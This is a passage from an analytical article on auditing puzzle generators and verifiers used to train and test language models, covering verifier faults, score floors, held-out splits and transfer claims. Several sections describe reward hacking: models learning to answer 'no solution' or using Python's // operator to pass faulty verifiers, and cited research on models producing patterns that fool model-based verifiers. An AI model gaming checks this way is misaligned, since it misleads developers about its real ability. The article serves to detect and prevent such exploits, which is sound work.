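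Reasoning Gym has had a similar problem in CodeIO, a task in which the model predicts a program's output. RawthiL's *Codeio misleading prompts* gives an example in which the prompt asks for the answer as a JSON object, a standard format that labels each value. A model gave the three correct numbers in a labelled object, but the stored answer was a plain list of the same numbers, and the verifier gave a score of 0. RawthiL's test call puts the object where the stored answer should go, so the test is worth rerunning with the two in the right order. Even so, the prompt and the stored answer clearly don't match. Stojanovski and colleagues intended the library to provide "fully automatic, unambiguous rewards", but this prompt misleads the model about the format of the stored answer.

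The first step of the audit wouldn't reveal this, because the stored list passes. To find such faults, an auditor can write an answer for each rule in the prompt that breaks only that rule, which the verifier should reject. The auditor can also look for the sentence in the prompt that supports each condition in the code.

### 6. Score answers that involve no reasoning

The last step is to submit answers that a model could give without solving the puzzle: an empty string, "no solution", a copy of the puzzle, the most common stored answer, and a random legal answer. The best score among them is the task's *floor*, and a model's score means little unless it is clearly above that floor.

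In the original fifteen-puzzle task, always answering "no solution" earned about half of the marks. Outside the puzzle libraries, *Fix accuracy reward for math* (lewtun, 2025) corrected a mathematics verifier that gave the full reward to any response whenever it couldn't read the stored answer.

Some tasks have a high floor even when nothing is wrong with them, because they have few possible answers. One zebra puzzle in *rg zebra puzzles instruct 100k*, another set of Reasoning Gym puzzles on Hugging Face, has only four possible answers, the names of the people in it.

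The auditor should also test the verifier with answers that break the puzzle's rules. Enigmata's verifiers for Countdown and Game24 accepted operators other than addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. One hard Game24 puzzle is to make 24 from 3, 3, 8 and 8. The legitimate solution is 8 ÷ (3 − 8 ÷ 3). But Python's // operator divides and rounds down, so 3 // 8 is 0. If a verifier allows it, the player can write 3 × 8 + 3 // 8, which uses all four numbers and equals 24.

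### Why the floor needs measuring

Calculating the floor instead of measuring it can give a figure that is far too low. For each AutoLogi puzzle, Zhu and colleagues divide the number of valid arrangements by the number of possible ones, which gives the chance that a random guess is right. This works if the guesser picks uniformly from the possible arrangements. The same reasoning would put the floor for the fifteen puzzle close to zero, because random slides hardly ever restore a scrambled board. The actual floor was 51% because of an answer that the calculation leaves out.

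Keshari found that random play in eight Procgen games scored between −2.66 (FruitBot) and 3.28 (CoinRun), so zero is the wrong baseline for most of them. He also found that a trained agent's score relative to random play can depend on how the evaluator chooses the agent's actions. The agent assigns a probability to each action, and the evaluator can either sample from these probabilities or always take the most likely action.

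In the game Miner, the agents scored 5.93 on unseen levels when Keshari sampled actions from their predicted probabilities, about five times the random-play score of 1.17. When he always chose their most likely action, the same agents scored 0.60, below random play, and this happened in all six runs. In FruitBot, choosing the most likely action scored higher than sampling (25.79 against 22.89), so no standard correction would work for both games.

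Keshari's experiments involve game-playing agents with a small training budget, so the size of these effects doesn't carry over to language models, but the choice of how to sample matters for them too. Language models also assign probabilities to their possible next words, and a setting called temperature controls how strongly the output favours the most likely ones. Xu and colleagues let their parallel method adjust the test temperature as it goes, while the ordinary training runs keep it fixed. Part of the difference between their methods could therefore come from sampling rather than from what the models learned. An evaluator should use the same fixed temperature for every model, and score trivial answers on the same puzzles and with the same verifier as the models' answers.

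### What faults do to a score

Faults can also lower the *ceiling*, the score that a perfect solver would get. Let a be the share of puzzles that a model really solves, w the share of wrong answers that the verifier accepts, and r the share of right answers that it rejects. The reported score s is then

s = a(1 − r) + (1 − a)w = w + a(1 − r − w).

If a verifier accepts a fraction w of wrong answers and rejects a fraction r of right ones, a model that solves nothing scores w and a perfect model scores 1 − r. These errors also shrink the gap between models' scores. For example, if a verifier accepts no wrong answers but rejects 14% of right ones, two models that really solve 50% and 90% of the puzzles would score 43.0% and 77.4%, reducing the gap from 40 points to about 34.

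The 14% comes from mathematics, where *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) reports that rule-based verifiers recognised only 86% of correct answers on average across several datasets. The verifiers were reliable when an answer closely matched the format of the reference and much less so when the format was unusual. They also rejected a larger share of right answers as the models became stronger, so an evaluator can't measure r once and subtract it from every score. Puzzle answers usually have a stricter format than mathematical ones, which should help, but the CodeIO example shows that it doesn't remove the problem.

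In Enigmata's magic-square task, a model that gave the reference answers could score at most about 51%. The maximum could be higher for puzzles that have another solution without negative numbers.

Faults in one or two tasks can shift an average over 35 tasks by about as much as the differences that papers report as results. If all the tasks count equally, each is worth 2.9 points. A model that learned only to answer "no solution" in the fifteen puzzle would gain about 1.5 points overall, and the magic-square fault would lower a perfect solver's score by about 1.4. On the corrected test, Xu and colleagues' ordinary training runs averaged 75.4% and their new method 77.6%, a difference of 2.2 points. With the original faults in place, a gap of that size could come largely from one model learning a trivial answer in one or two tasks.

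Faults in opposite directions can also cancel out in the average. A model that gained 1.5 points from the fifteen puzzle and lost 1.4 on magic squares would have nearly the right average but the wrong score on both tasks, so evaluators should publish the scores for each task. If strong models all stop at about 50% on a task, its code is worth checking.

Verifiers that reject right answers lower the highest score a model can get, which matters most for models that score near the top. At least six of Enigmata's 13 faulty verifiers did this. If each of the six rejected a fifth of right answers, a perfect solver would average 96.6%, and readers would probably blame the model for the missing 3.4 points.

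The six steps find particular faults, but estimating an overall error rate requires people to mark a sample of real answers. Zhu and colleagues took 90 AutoLogi puzzles, had Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer them, and asked three people to vote on whether each answer was right. The verifiers' results differed from the vote in three cases, or about 3%, while GPT-4 Turbo's judgements of the same answers differed in 17. With only 90 cases, the verifiers' true error rate could be anywhere from just under 1% to about 9%. Even so, the comparison suggests that programs mark logic puzzles more accurately than a language model of that generation. Nobody has made the same measurement for Enigmata, so the result is little help in comparing it with AutoLogi.

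### Why training with the same verifier makes faults worse

A fault in the verifier adds some error to the score when a library is used only for testing. If developers also train on the library, the model can learn to give wrong answers that the verifier accepts.

A model that can't yet solve the fifteen puzzle can learn to answer "no solution" to every board if it trains on the original Enigmata boards, and it would then score about 51%. In training with eight answers per board, an unsolvable board might get one "no solution" and seven useless sequences of moves. Only "no solution" earns a reward, so training makes that answer more likely. On a solvable board, all eight answers earn 0, and the model learns nothing. As long as the model solves no boards, training rewards "no solution" about half of the time and never makes it less likely.

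New test boards don't reveal the problem if the same generator makes them and the same verifier scores them. The model's score has risen from almost nothing to 51% and holds up on boards it has never seen, but it would score zero on the corrected boards, all of which have solutions. Held-out puzzles protect against memorisation but not against a fault in the program, because every set of puzzles it makes has the same fault.

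Verifiers that reject right answers can distort training too. If some Light Up puzzles have two valid solutions and the generator tends to store the one with lamps nearer the top left, training with an exact-match verifier will teach the model to place lamps nearer that corner. The trained model will then outscore an untrained one that solves just as many puzzles. In CodeIO, a model can learn to ignore the prompt's request for a JSON object, which would raise its score but make it slightly worse at following instructions.

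Research on mathematics provides direct evidence that models exploit weak verifiers in training. *Pitfalls of Rule- and Model-based Verifiers*, which presents the same research as *From Accuracy to Robustness* under another title, found that language-model verifiers wrongly accepted certain patterns as correct answers. During training, the models learned to produce those patterns, which artificially raised their rewards. Puzzle libraries mostly use rule-based verifiers, and the more common problem with these in that research was that they rejected correct answers. Xu and colleagues say that the extra operators in Countdown and Game24 enabled reward hacking, but they don't report how often models exploited them.

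A developer can check whether a model is exploiting a fault in the verifier by scoring some of its answers with a second verifier throughout training. If the training reward keeps rising while the second score stays flat, the model is probably exploiting a fault. Reading a few dozen of the highest-scoring answers also helps, since repeated "no solution" answers are easy to spot. Saving the answers from every test is useful too. If someone later finds a fault in the verifier, the evaluator can fix it and rescore the saved answers, but a model trained on the faulty reward has to be retrained.

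It is unclear how much all this changed results on Enigmata. Xu and colleagues plot the progress of models trained on the original data alongside that of models trained on the corrected data. To make the scores more comparable, they left out the crosswords and gave each task the same weight in both sets. But they didn't test the first group of models on the corrected puzzles or with the corrected verifiers, and they call the comparison approximate. Each curve reflects both the training data and the test, so a gap between the curves could mean that one group learned more or that one test was fairer.

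Testing both groups on the corrected puzzles would separate these effects. If the models trained on the original data did nearly as well as the others, the faults had mainly distorted the scoring. If they did much worse, the faults had damaged the training.

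## Deciding what to hold back for testing

Even when the generator and verifier work, the meaning of a test score depends on how much the test differs from the training material. An evaluator can hold back anything from one seed to every puzzle. Holding back more leaves less to train on but tests generalization more broadly. The evaluator has to decide what to hold back before training starts, because a task no longer counts as held out once the model has trained on it.

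### New seeds

The easiest test to set up keeps the task and settings the same and changes only the seed. *Sequential Beats Joint* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used it to compare ways of training small language models on three Reasoning Gym tasks (Countdown, zebra puzzles, and knights and knaves). Each task had 20,000 training instances generated with seed 1 and 512 test instances generated with seed 42. The best method raised a 1.7-billion-parameter model's score on knights and knaves from 0.4% to 92.6%, compared with 56.6% for its larger teacher model.

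This shows that the small model learned to solve six-character puzzles from this generator, but not that it reasons better than its teacher, which had no such practice in the experiment. Li and colleagues used mathematics problems rather than Reasoning Gym puzzles to compare their method with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate worked solutions. They explained that Reasoning Gym's puzzles come from fixed templates and look nearly identical within a task, so a fine-tuned model can score well largely by memorising patterns.

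Different seeds don't guarantee different puzzles either. Suppose a library generates each puzzle from a number it gets by adding the puzzle's position in the set to the seed. A training set of 20,000 puzzles with seed 1 then uses the numbers 1 to 20,000, and a test set of 512 puzzles with seed 42 uses 42 to 553, so every test puzzle is also in the training set. When the seeds are close together, it's worth comparing the two sets directly, which takes seconds.

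### How often a new instance is a repeat

The claim by Stojanovski and colleagues that generated puzzles prevent memorisation depends on how many different instances a generator can make. Suppose it can make N, all equally likely, and the training set contains M random draws. Each draw misses a given test instance with probability 1 − 1/N, so all M draws miss it with probability (1 − 1/N)^M. The expected share of test instances that the model has already seen is

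1 − (1 − 1/N)^M.

With 20,000 draws, as in the experiments by Li and colleagues, the share is:

- about 76% for N = 14,168, the most boards that the hard eight-queens task allows;
- about 18% for N = 100,000;
- about 2% for N = 1,000,000.

The share of test puzzles the model has already seen can be much higher if the generator favours some puzzles. If half of the generator's output comes from the same 1,000 puzzles and the rest is spread over a million, the model will have seen about half of the test set rather than 2%.

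Exact repeats of four-number Countdown puzzles should be very rare. There are about 4.4 million ways to choose four numbers from 1 to 100 if a number can be chosen more than once and order doesn't matter, and each choice usually allows many targets. However, Li and colleagues also included puzzles with three numbers, which have only 171,700 combinations. If half of their training puzzles have three numbers, about 6% of the three-number test puzzles will use a combination from training, though usually with a different target.

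There are only 288 completed 4×4 Sudoku grids, so 20,000 training puzzles would almost certainly include every possible solution. A model that had memorised the grids could solve a test puzzle by picking the one that fits the clues, without any deduction. A search for identical text would find little overlap between the training and test puzzles, because there are 12,870 ways to blank out half of the 16 cells, which gives up to 3.7 million puzzles.

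N should therefore count whatever the model might memorise, whether that is a whole puzzle, a solution or a single clue. Enigmata's crosswords had the same weakness because they shared clues. An evaluator can avoid it in 4×4 Sudoku by holding back solutions. Relabelling the digits turns each solved grid into 23 others, so the 288 grids form 12 families of 24. Reserving two whole families for testing leaves 240 grids for training and ensures that no test solution is a relabelled copy of a training solution.

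New instances thus rule out recitation only when the number of possible solutions is very large.

### Harder settings

An evaluator can also train a model on small puzzles and test it on larger ones, which takes almost no extra work because only the generator's settings change. Success is good evidence that the model has learned a method, since it can't have memorised solutions to puzzles of a size it wasn't trained on.

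The training and test ranges must not overlap. Reasoning Gym's easy and hard lists can't be used as these ranges for Countdown, because both include puzzles with four to six numbers. If the difficulty rises during training, the evaluator should also record the highest level each model reached.

Li and colleagues trained models on knights and knaves puzzles with six characters and then tested them on harder ones. The share of puzzles solved in a single attempt fell as the difficulty rose, but the share solved at least once in 128 attempts (pass@128) stayed high. They conclude that the capability transfers across difficulty levels.

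The pass@128 result is weaker evidence than it looks. A puzzle with six characters has 64 possible answers, so random guessing would find the right one within 128 attempts 87% of the time, and 39% of the time with eight characters. Random guessing would succeed on a single attempt less than 2% of the time in both cases, so single-attempt accuracy is the better measure for this task.

Testing at several sizes helps to show whether a model lacks a method that works on larger puzzles or makes small errors that add up over a long answer, as in the spiral-matrix task. If the score falls gradually, in line with a constant error rate per step, small errors are the more likely explanation. A sudden collapse just above the largest training size suggests that the model's method doesn't work on larger puzzles.

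### Changed wording and changed rules

Changing the wording tests whether a model depends on particular phrases. Reasoning Gym's stylistic parameters already vary some of the wording, but names that the generator uses in training aren't held back, so the evaluator needs new names or a completely rewritten prompt. This takes little work because the answers stay the same. A model that passes doesn't rely on the template, but it may still rely on having practised these exact rules.

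Changing the rules is a tougher test, because a remembered method can give the wrong answer. In *PHANTOM RECALL*, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) took 25 classic riddles and logic puzzles and wrote 149 variants by hand, changing details so that the well-known answer no longer fits. In one classic riddle, a dog crosses a river without using a bridge or getting wet, because the river is frozen. In their version, the dog crosses on a hot, rainy day without getting "a single fur wet", and the intended answer appears to be that the dog is bald.

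Mukhopadhyay and colleagues tested eleven models, the strongest of which were nearly perfect on the original puzzles. On the variants, OpenAI's o3 scored 59.7%, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 58.4%, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 54.4% and OpenAI's GPT-4o 29.5%. Five open models scored between 22% and 50%. The models often answered a variant with the stock solution to the original puzzle, an error the researchers call phantom recall. Adding instructions, such as not to make assumptions about missing information, raised the open models' scores by 5 to 10 points, but most of the errors remained.

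Not every wrong answer comes from memory, since even a careful reader might reject a solution as strange as the bald dog. Partly for this reason, Mukhopadhyay and colleagues rewrote 43 of the more open-ended variants to narrow the possible answers. The models also date from 2025 or earlier and were presumably trained on the riddles in ordinary text rather than through reinforcement learning on a generator, so we can't use the figures to predict how a current model would behave after training on Reasoning Gym. But they show that a nearly perfect score on a familiar puzzle can fall by about 40 points when the puzzle changes.

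The same can be done with a generator, but it takes more than editing the prompt. Suppose an evaluator changes the knights-and-knaves rules so that sages lie and fools tell the truth. In the earlier example, Zoey says that Riley is a fool, and Riley says that at least one of them is a sage. Under the new rules this puzzle has no solution:

- If Zoey is telling the truth, Riley is a truthful fool. But then neither of them is a sage, and Riley's statement is false.
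- If Zoey is lying, both of them are lying sages. But then Riley's statement is true.

The evaluator therefore has to change the generator, produce new puzzles and check the code again.

Changing a rule may also make a task easier or harder, so the evaluator can test the model from before training on both versions. If training adds 50 points on the original rules and 45 on the new ones, most of what the model learned carries over. If it adds only 5 on the new ones, the model has mainly learned the old rules.

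### Held-out tasks

Holding back whole tasks shows whether practice on some puzzles helps with others. Stojanovski and colleagues trained a model on several tasks in a category and tested it on another task from the same category. They also trained models on one category and tested them on others. The second design separates training from testing more fully, because two tasks in a category may need similar methods.

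A random split can easily put similar tasks in both the training set and the test set. SynLogic has three tasks about matching brackets: Dyck Language, Dyck Language Errors and Dyck Language Reasoning Errors. It also has two about sorting words and two about spatial reasoning. If an evaluator holds out five of the 35 tasks at random and one of them is about brackets, there is a 99% chance that at least one other bracket task stays in the training set. It is safer to group the tasks by the method that solves them and hold back entire groups.

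Success on a held-out task shows that something carried over from training, but the model may have learned to search systematically or only to put its answer in the right tags. To help tell these apart, testers can give both the trained and untrained models a few worked examples of the answer format, or score the format separately.

The main drawback of holding out tasks is that it leaves less training material. Tasks also vary so much that results on one or two held-out tasks are weak evidence about the rest. In the same-category experiments, Stojanovski and colleagues held out one task per category and used 50 problems per task. With 50 problems, the standard error can reach 7 points, although comparing two models on the same problems usually reduces it. They also repeated the training run, which measures how much runs vary but can't make up for the small number of tasks.

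Held-out tasks also stop being a fair test once developers use them to choose a model. If they try 20 training recipes and keep the one with the best held-out score, they need other tasks for the final result.

### Another library

A library other than the one used for training usually has different prompts, answer formats and verifiers, so a model that does well on it hasn't merely learned the training library's quirks or exploited a fault in its code. But the evaluator has to install and audit a second set of programs, and a model can lose marks because the new library expects a different answer format.

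Training a model on one library and testing it on another is less informative when the libraries share tasks. SynLogic and Enigmata both include Sudoku, for example, so Enigmata's Sudoku is a weaker test of a model trained on SynLogic than a held-out SynLogic task with unfamiliar rules. An evaluator can account for this by reporting one score for the shared tasks and another for the rest.

In *Scaling the Scaling Logic*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe a way to produce new logic tasks automatically. In one experiment, they applied it to 30 of Enigmata's tasks. They sensibly reported the resulting models' scores on SynLogic and several other benchmarks, and not on Enigmata's own test set. But SynLogic overlaps with Enigmata, so the 2-point improvement on SynLogic may not reflect entirely new skills.

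### Repeated tasks in SynLogic's benchmarks

A puzzle library's makers may have copied tasks from established benchmarks, so those benchmarks are not necessarily a more independent test than another puzzle library. Liu and colleagues took tasks for SynLogic from BIG-Bench Hard (BBH) and BIG-Bench Extra Hard (BBEH), two collections of 23 reasoning tasks each, and from KOR-Bench, which tests reasoning with rules that depend little on outside knowledge. For example, Boolean Expressions, Object Counting, Web of Lies and Word Sorting are in both SynLogic and BBH. Liu and colleagues then used all three benchmarks to measure their models' logical reasoning.

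Liu and colleagues acknowledge the overlap. They argue that an exact match with a benchmark question is very unlikely because their generators can produce so many different instances, and they report that they checked and found no identical samples.

The formula above supports this argument for tasks with millions of possible instances, and the check is useful evidence that the model can't simply recite the benchmark's answers. But the check doesn't account for practice on the tasks themselves. The Hard training set has about 940 instances per task on average, so a model may have solved hundreds of Boolean expressions before being tested on the ones in BBH. It has learned the task's rules and a working method, while a model trained on other data may be seeing the task for the first time.

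Their own comparison gives a hint of how much this could matter. They trained one model on mathematics and programming and another on the same two subjects plus SynLogic, for the same number of steps. These are the scores:

| Benchmark | Without SynLogic | With SynLogic | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBEH | 18.5% | 28.6% | 10.1 |
| KOR-Bench | 58.6% | 65.0% | 6.4 |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 55.2% | 57.5% | 2.3 |
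| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 34.5% | 35.8% | 1.3 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 39.5% | 40.7% | 1.2 |

BBEH and KOR-Bench, the two benchmarks that share tasks with SynLogic, show the largest gains. Practice on those tasks could explain this, but so could a general improvement in logical reasoning from training on SynLogic, because these two benchmarks test logic more directly than the other three do.

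Overlap doesn't guarantee a high score either. The 7-billion-parameter SynLogic model scored 8.0% on BBEH, while the ordinary instruction-tuned model of the same size scored 12.4%.

Separate scores for the BBEH tasks that SynLogic shares and those it doesn't would help explain any gain on BBEH. A similar gain on both groups would suggest broader reasoning, while a gain only on the shared tasks would suggest practice. Calculating these scores requires no new training, only sorting the existing answers by task.

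### Benchmarks that are not puzzles

Most people want to know whether practice on puzzles makes a model better at other work, and benchmarks in science, mathematics or programming come closest to measuring this. For example, a gain on GPQA Diamond can't come from knowing the rules of a puzzle such as Minesweeper. The models compared have to differ only in their puzzle training, as in the SynLogic experiment, because almost any other change in the training data could also affect the result.

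These benchmarks bring back a risk that generators were meant to remove, that of leaked questions. They can also be small. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points, and a gain of 1.3 points is less than half a problem.

Training can make a model much better at logic puzzles without making it better at chemistry, so scores outside puzzles may stay flat even when training worked. A held-out puzzle task would detect the improvement.

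### What a maintainer can keep back

All these choices depend on the evaluator knowing what a model trained on. When outside developers trained the model, a library's maintainer can control only what those developers could obtain, and has three main options for doing so.

**Private tasks.** The maintainer writes some generators and verifiers and never publishes them. Developers can't train on those tasks directly, although they may have trained on similar ones. This gives the strongest protection, but outsiders can't audit the code. Xu and colleagues could correct Enigmata's faults because its programs and data were public. If a private verifier rejected half of the right answers, the fault might go unnoticed for years. The tasks are also hard to keep secret, because testing a model that runs only on its developer's servers requires sending the puzzles to that developer.

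**Withheld seeds and settings.** The maintainer publishes the code but not the test's seeds or exact ranges. Anyone can then audit the programs, and nobody can train on the exact test set except by chance. After the test, the maintainer can publish the seeds and settings so that others can repeat it. The protection is weak, however, because a developer with the code can train on every setting the test might use. For example, if a maintainer releases a Countdown generator and secretly tests models on puzzles with seven numbers, a developer can train on puzzles with three to ten.

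**Newly synthesised tasks.** The maintainer can keep producing tasks that didn't exist when the model was trained. This used to require a programmer for every task, but Liu, Wu and colleagues have language models do most of the work. They started with 400 tasks and ended with 953 after two rounds. For each new task, the system works as follows:

1. A model reads an existing task, writes a generator and a verifier for a changed version, and runs them to find errors.
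2. Automatic checks and a second model look for problems with the format, wording and difficulty.
3. Several independently written solvers answer each puzzle, and the majority answer becomes the reference.
4. Five other models see only the text of the puzzle and write code to solve it. The system accepts the task if at least three of them reach the reference answer.

If a task fails, the first model can revise it and try again. In a sample of 100 attempts, the system accepted 55 tasks at an average cost of $1.18 each, including the cost of the failures.

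Some of the new tasks change the problem substantially. One original task asks the solver to schedule as many activities as possible, given each activity's duration and deadline. The new version adds an earliest start time for each, so waiting may be better than starting another activity at once. Other changes are smaller. In another puzzle, the solver has to give as many students as possible the same number of stickers. The new version increases the number of students from five to 50 and requires the shared number of stickers to be odd. A maintainer who wants to test models on new rules would have to choose tasks with substantial changes, like the scheduling one.

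Liu, Wu and colleagues designed the system for training and released its tasks, so those tasks are no longer held back. A maintainer could run the same process privately, but a test needs stricter standards. All five reviewers agreed with the reference answer on only 32 of the 55 accepted tasks. Requiring full agreement would raise the cost to about $2 per task, which is still cheap, but it might remove hard tasks as well as ambiguous ones. The system already tends to reject harder tasks because it can keep only tasks that its models can build and solve.

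The model that writes the tasks can also bias the test. When a DeepSeek model wrote them, another DeepSeek model scored 65.7% on the new tasks and 59.1% on the originals. Liu, Wu and colleagues attribute this 6.6-point increase to the two models being related. But Doubao, an unrelated model from ByteDance, also scored 2.6 points higher on the new tasks, so they may have been slightly easier for all models. In that case, the relationship between the DeepSeek models would account for about 4 points, enough to change the order of two closely matched models. Using several unrelated models to write the tasks would reduce this advantage.

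Keeping the programs and puzzles private prevents developers from training on them, but it also prevents readers from checking the verifier or repeating the result. Readers then have to trust the maintainer's code and choice of which models to test.

A maintainer can have some of both by keeping each set of tasks private until the test is over and then publishing everything, including the models' answers. Outsiders can then find faults and rescore the answers, and the maintainer writes new tasks for the next round. To show that the tasks didn't change after the results came in, the maintainer can publish a cryptographic hash of the files before the test, a short code that won't match if the files are edited. Scores from different rounds won't be directly comparable, so the maintainer also has to run some older models on each new set. This is possible only while those models remain available.

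## What training on the generators changes, and how far the gains carry

Training on a puzzle library usually makes a model much better at that library's puzzles. After reinforcement learning on SynLogic, a 7-billion-parameter model's score on the library's validation puzzles rose from 2.8% to 44.4%. Its score on KOR-Bench, a logic benchmark from another team, rose from 11.6% to 48.1%. That second gain probably overstates how much the puzzle training transferred, because the ordinary chat version of the same model already scored 38.6% on KOR-Bench.

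Stojanovski and colleagues used Reasoning Gym to train *instruct* models, which had already been trained to answer questions and follow directions. Liu and colleagues used SynLogic to train *base* models, which had only learned to continue text. A base model has more to gain from any training that rewards it for answering questions, so the sizes of the gains in the two papers aren't comparable.

### Reasoning Gym: held-out tasks in the same category

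In their first experiment, which held out one task per category, Stojanovski and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba. These are the scores on the held-out tasks:

| Category | Before training | After training | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 5.0% | 16.7% | 11.7 |
| Algorithms | 52.3% | 59.7% | 7.4 |
| Arithmetic | 89.7% | 96.0% | 6.3 |
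| Games | 0.0% | 3.3% | 3.3 |
| Cognition | 40.3% | 42.3% | 2.0 |

The paper labels these scores "Acc@3", which could mean an average over the three runs in each experiment or the share of problems solved at least once in three tries. They are presumably averages, because the share of 50 problems solved would be a multiple of 2%, and 16.7% isn't.

With so few problems, the standard error can reach 7 points, so the gains of 2.0 points in cognition and 7.4 points in algorithms could easily be chance. Only the algebra gain is fairly convincing by itself. The five results are stronger evidence together, because if training had no effect, all five scores would rise only about 3% of the time.

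Games had the smallest score after training, 3.3%, but Stojanovski and colleagues say the rise from zero suggests that training "can bootstrap entirely new reasoning capabilities". That score is equivalent to five correct answers out of 150. If the trained and untrained models were equally good and all the answers were independent, all five correct answers would come from the same model about 6% of the time. Zero correct answers out of 150 is also compatible with a true success rate of up to 2%, so the untrained model may already have been able to solve a few of these puzzles. A better test of the claim would sample hundreds of answers per puzzle from the untrained model and check whether any are correct.

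For the tasks the same models trained on, the paper gives only reward curves, which include the bonus for formatting and so don't show separately how much the models improved at solving the puzzles. The closest available results for models tested on the generators they trained on come from the experiments on difficulty. In a later version of the paper, Stojanovski and colleagues compared models trained on gradually harder puzzles with models trained on all difficulties at once. When asked to spell four-letter words backwards, the models trained on gradually harder puzzles scored 70.67% and the others scored 30.00%. The corresponding scores were 30.67% and 4.00% for counting primes, and 20.00% and 6.67% for 4×4 Sudoku.

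These models trained on the same tasks, and the order of training alone changed one score by 41 points, more than any gain from transfer in the paper. Knowing that a model was "trained on Reasoning Gym" is therefore little help in predicting how well it will do on the library's own puzzles.

### Reasoning Gym: other categories

In the second experiment, Stojanovski and colleagues trained a model on one category and tested it on others. They report two training categories for each test:

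| Test category | Before training | Score after training on one category | Score after training on another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 23.8% | Algorithms: 52.9% | Games: 45.6% |
| Geometry | 0.8% | Algorithms: 23.2% | Games: 6.8% |
| Arithmetic | 29.6% | Algebra: 46.1% | Algorithms: 45.2% |
| Cognition | 11.6% | Logic: 24.9% | Games: 24.7% |
| Graphs | 19.8% | Logic: 28.9% | Games: 22.5% |
| Algorithms | 13.5% | Algebra: 20.7% | Logic: 16.4% |
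| Games | 8.4% | Algebra: 9.2% | Logic: 7.6% |
| ARC | 6.5% | Algebra: 4.2% | Games: 4.3% |

The changes range from a gain of 29.1 points (trained on algorithms, tested on algebra) to a loss of 2.3 (trained on algebra, tested on ARC). Thirteen of the 16 scores rose, and the average change was a gain of 9.7 points. In the first experiment, where the training and test tasks came from the same category, the average gain was only 6.1 points.

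This is the opposite of what one would expect, and differences between the tests partly explain it. The held-out arithmetic task in the first experiment was so easy that the untrained model scored 89.7%, which left little room for improvement. In the second experiment, it scored 29.6% on arithmetic. The second table also covers 16 of the 29 possible combinations of training and test categories. If the researchers chose which to report after seeing the results, the average would be too favourable.

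Stojanovski and colleagues conclude that the models learned transferable reasoning skills, such as following a procedure or satisfying constraints. The gains could also come from learning the answer format. Although the reported scores leave out the formatting bonus, a model that learns to put its answer in the place the verifier checks will improve in every category without reasoning any better.

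Several of the results fit this explanation. The model trained on games stopped improving early in its own category, yet it gained 21.8 points in algebra. It also scored almost the same in cognition as the model trained on logic (24.7% and 24.9%). In arithmetic, the models trained on algebra and on algorithms finished within a point of each other. When two models trained on different puzzles reach nearly the same score on a third kind, they probably improved because of something the two kinds of training share, such as the format or a tendency to work through problems at greater length.

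Better formatting explains the geometry scores less well. The models trained on algorithms and on games had the same incentive to format their answers, but one scored 23.2% and the other 6.8%. ARC scores fell slightly, although better formatting should have raised them if it had any effect. Formatting therefore probably explains a good part of the gains in this table, but not all of them.

To help measure that part, the researchers could train another copy of the model on the same puzzles and reward only the format, whether or not the answer is correct. If its algebra score also rose by 20 points, most of the apparent transfer would have nothing to do with algorithms or games. Stojanovski and colleagues don't report a control like this.

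### Reasoning Gym: mathematics and general knowledge

Stojanovski and colleagues trained the same Qwen model and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a model of similar size from Meta, on Reasoning Gym's algebra, arithmetic and geometry tasks. They tested both on two benchmarks outside the library, GSM8K (school maths problems) and MATH (harder competition problems).

| Model | GSM8K before | GSM8K after | MATH before | MATH after |
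|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 76.2% | 76.7% | 48.5% | 58.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 77.1% | 77.6% | 45.1% | 46.2% |

The standard errors are about 1.2 points for GSM8K and 0.7 for MATH. Both GSM8K gains are therefore well within the noise, and so is Llama's gain on MATH, even though Llama trained for 800 steps and Qwen for 600. Only Qwen's 9.7-point gain on MATH is clearly more than chance. Stojanovski and colleagues say the results validate "the real-world applicability of our approach", but one clear gain out of four is weak support for that claim. Stanley (2025), one of the library's makers, more modestly called the training runs "some small RL experiments" when he announced the paper.

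A difference in the prompts may be one reason Qwen improved on MATH but not on GSM8K. Each GSM8K prompt included eight worked examples, which show the model how to present its answer. The MATH prompts included none, so a model that had learned to finish with a clear answer would gain more on MATH. Using their own prompts, Qwen's developers reported a MATH score of about 66% for the same model without puzzle training, which is higher than its score in this experiment even after training. Some of the 9.7-point gain may therefore reflect ability that the model already had but did not show when tested before training. Llama gained only slightly under the same prompts, so the effect, whatever its cause, depends on the model.

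The later version of the paper adds BBH, on which the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on maths tasks rose from 8.68% to 16.34%, according to Stojanovski and colleagues. Both scores are suspiciously low. BBH includes tasks such as Boolean Expressions, where guessing true or false is right half the time. Liu and colleagues measured 62.7% for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen instruct model and 45.2% for the base model of that size. A smaller model should score lower, but not this much lower. The likeliest explanation is that the scoring software failed to recognise most of the smaller model's answers, in which case the improvement may only mean that the software recognised more of them after training.

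Training also raised scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects. The model trained on maths tasks gained 5.62 points in mathematics, 5.70 in physics, 4.40 in computer science and 4.19 in biology. A model trained on algorithmic tasks gained 4.26 points in psychology and 3.20 in engineering. Sorting numbers and rotating matrices can't have taught that model any psychology. It may have learned to compare the options more carefully, or just to end with a clear choice. Either would make it more useful, but only the first would improve its reasoning.

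#### Why gains in maths are weak evidence for Qwen models

There is another reason for caution about Qwen's gain on MATH. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025), a paper on extending reasoning from maths to other subjects, starts from earlier findings that maths scores can rise considerably even when the training rewards are random. Random rewards carry no information about which answers are correct, so when scores rise, training must have brought out something the model could already do.

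Reasoning Gym's rewards may still have helped, but a control with random rewards is needed before a rise in a maths score can be taken as a sign that the model learned some maths. The researchers would train the same model on the same puzzles for the same number of steps, but assign the rewards by coin toss. If MATH still rose by nine points, the verifiers would have contributed almost nothing to the original gain.

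Leaked questions may also explain some of the gain in maths. When Alibaba released Qwen2.5 in September 2024, MATH had been public for years and the AIME 2024 questions since February. Training on puzzles can't add those questions to a model's memory, but it could make the model better at using what it remembers. The contrast between Qwen and Llama in Reasoning Gym is a reason for caution, because Liu and colleagues trained only Qwen2.5 models on SynLogic. Without results from other model families, nobody can tell how much of the gain comes from the puzzles and how much from Qwen.

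### SynLogic: two comparisons with opposite messages

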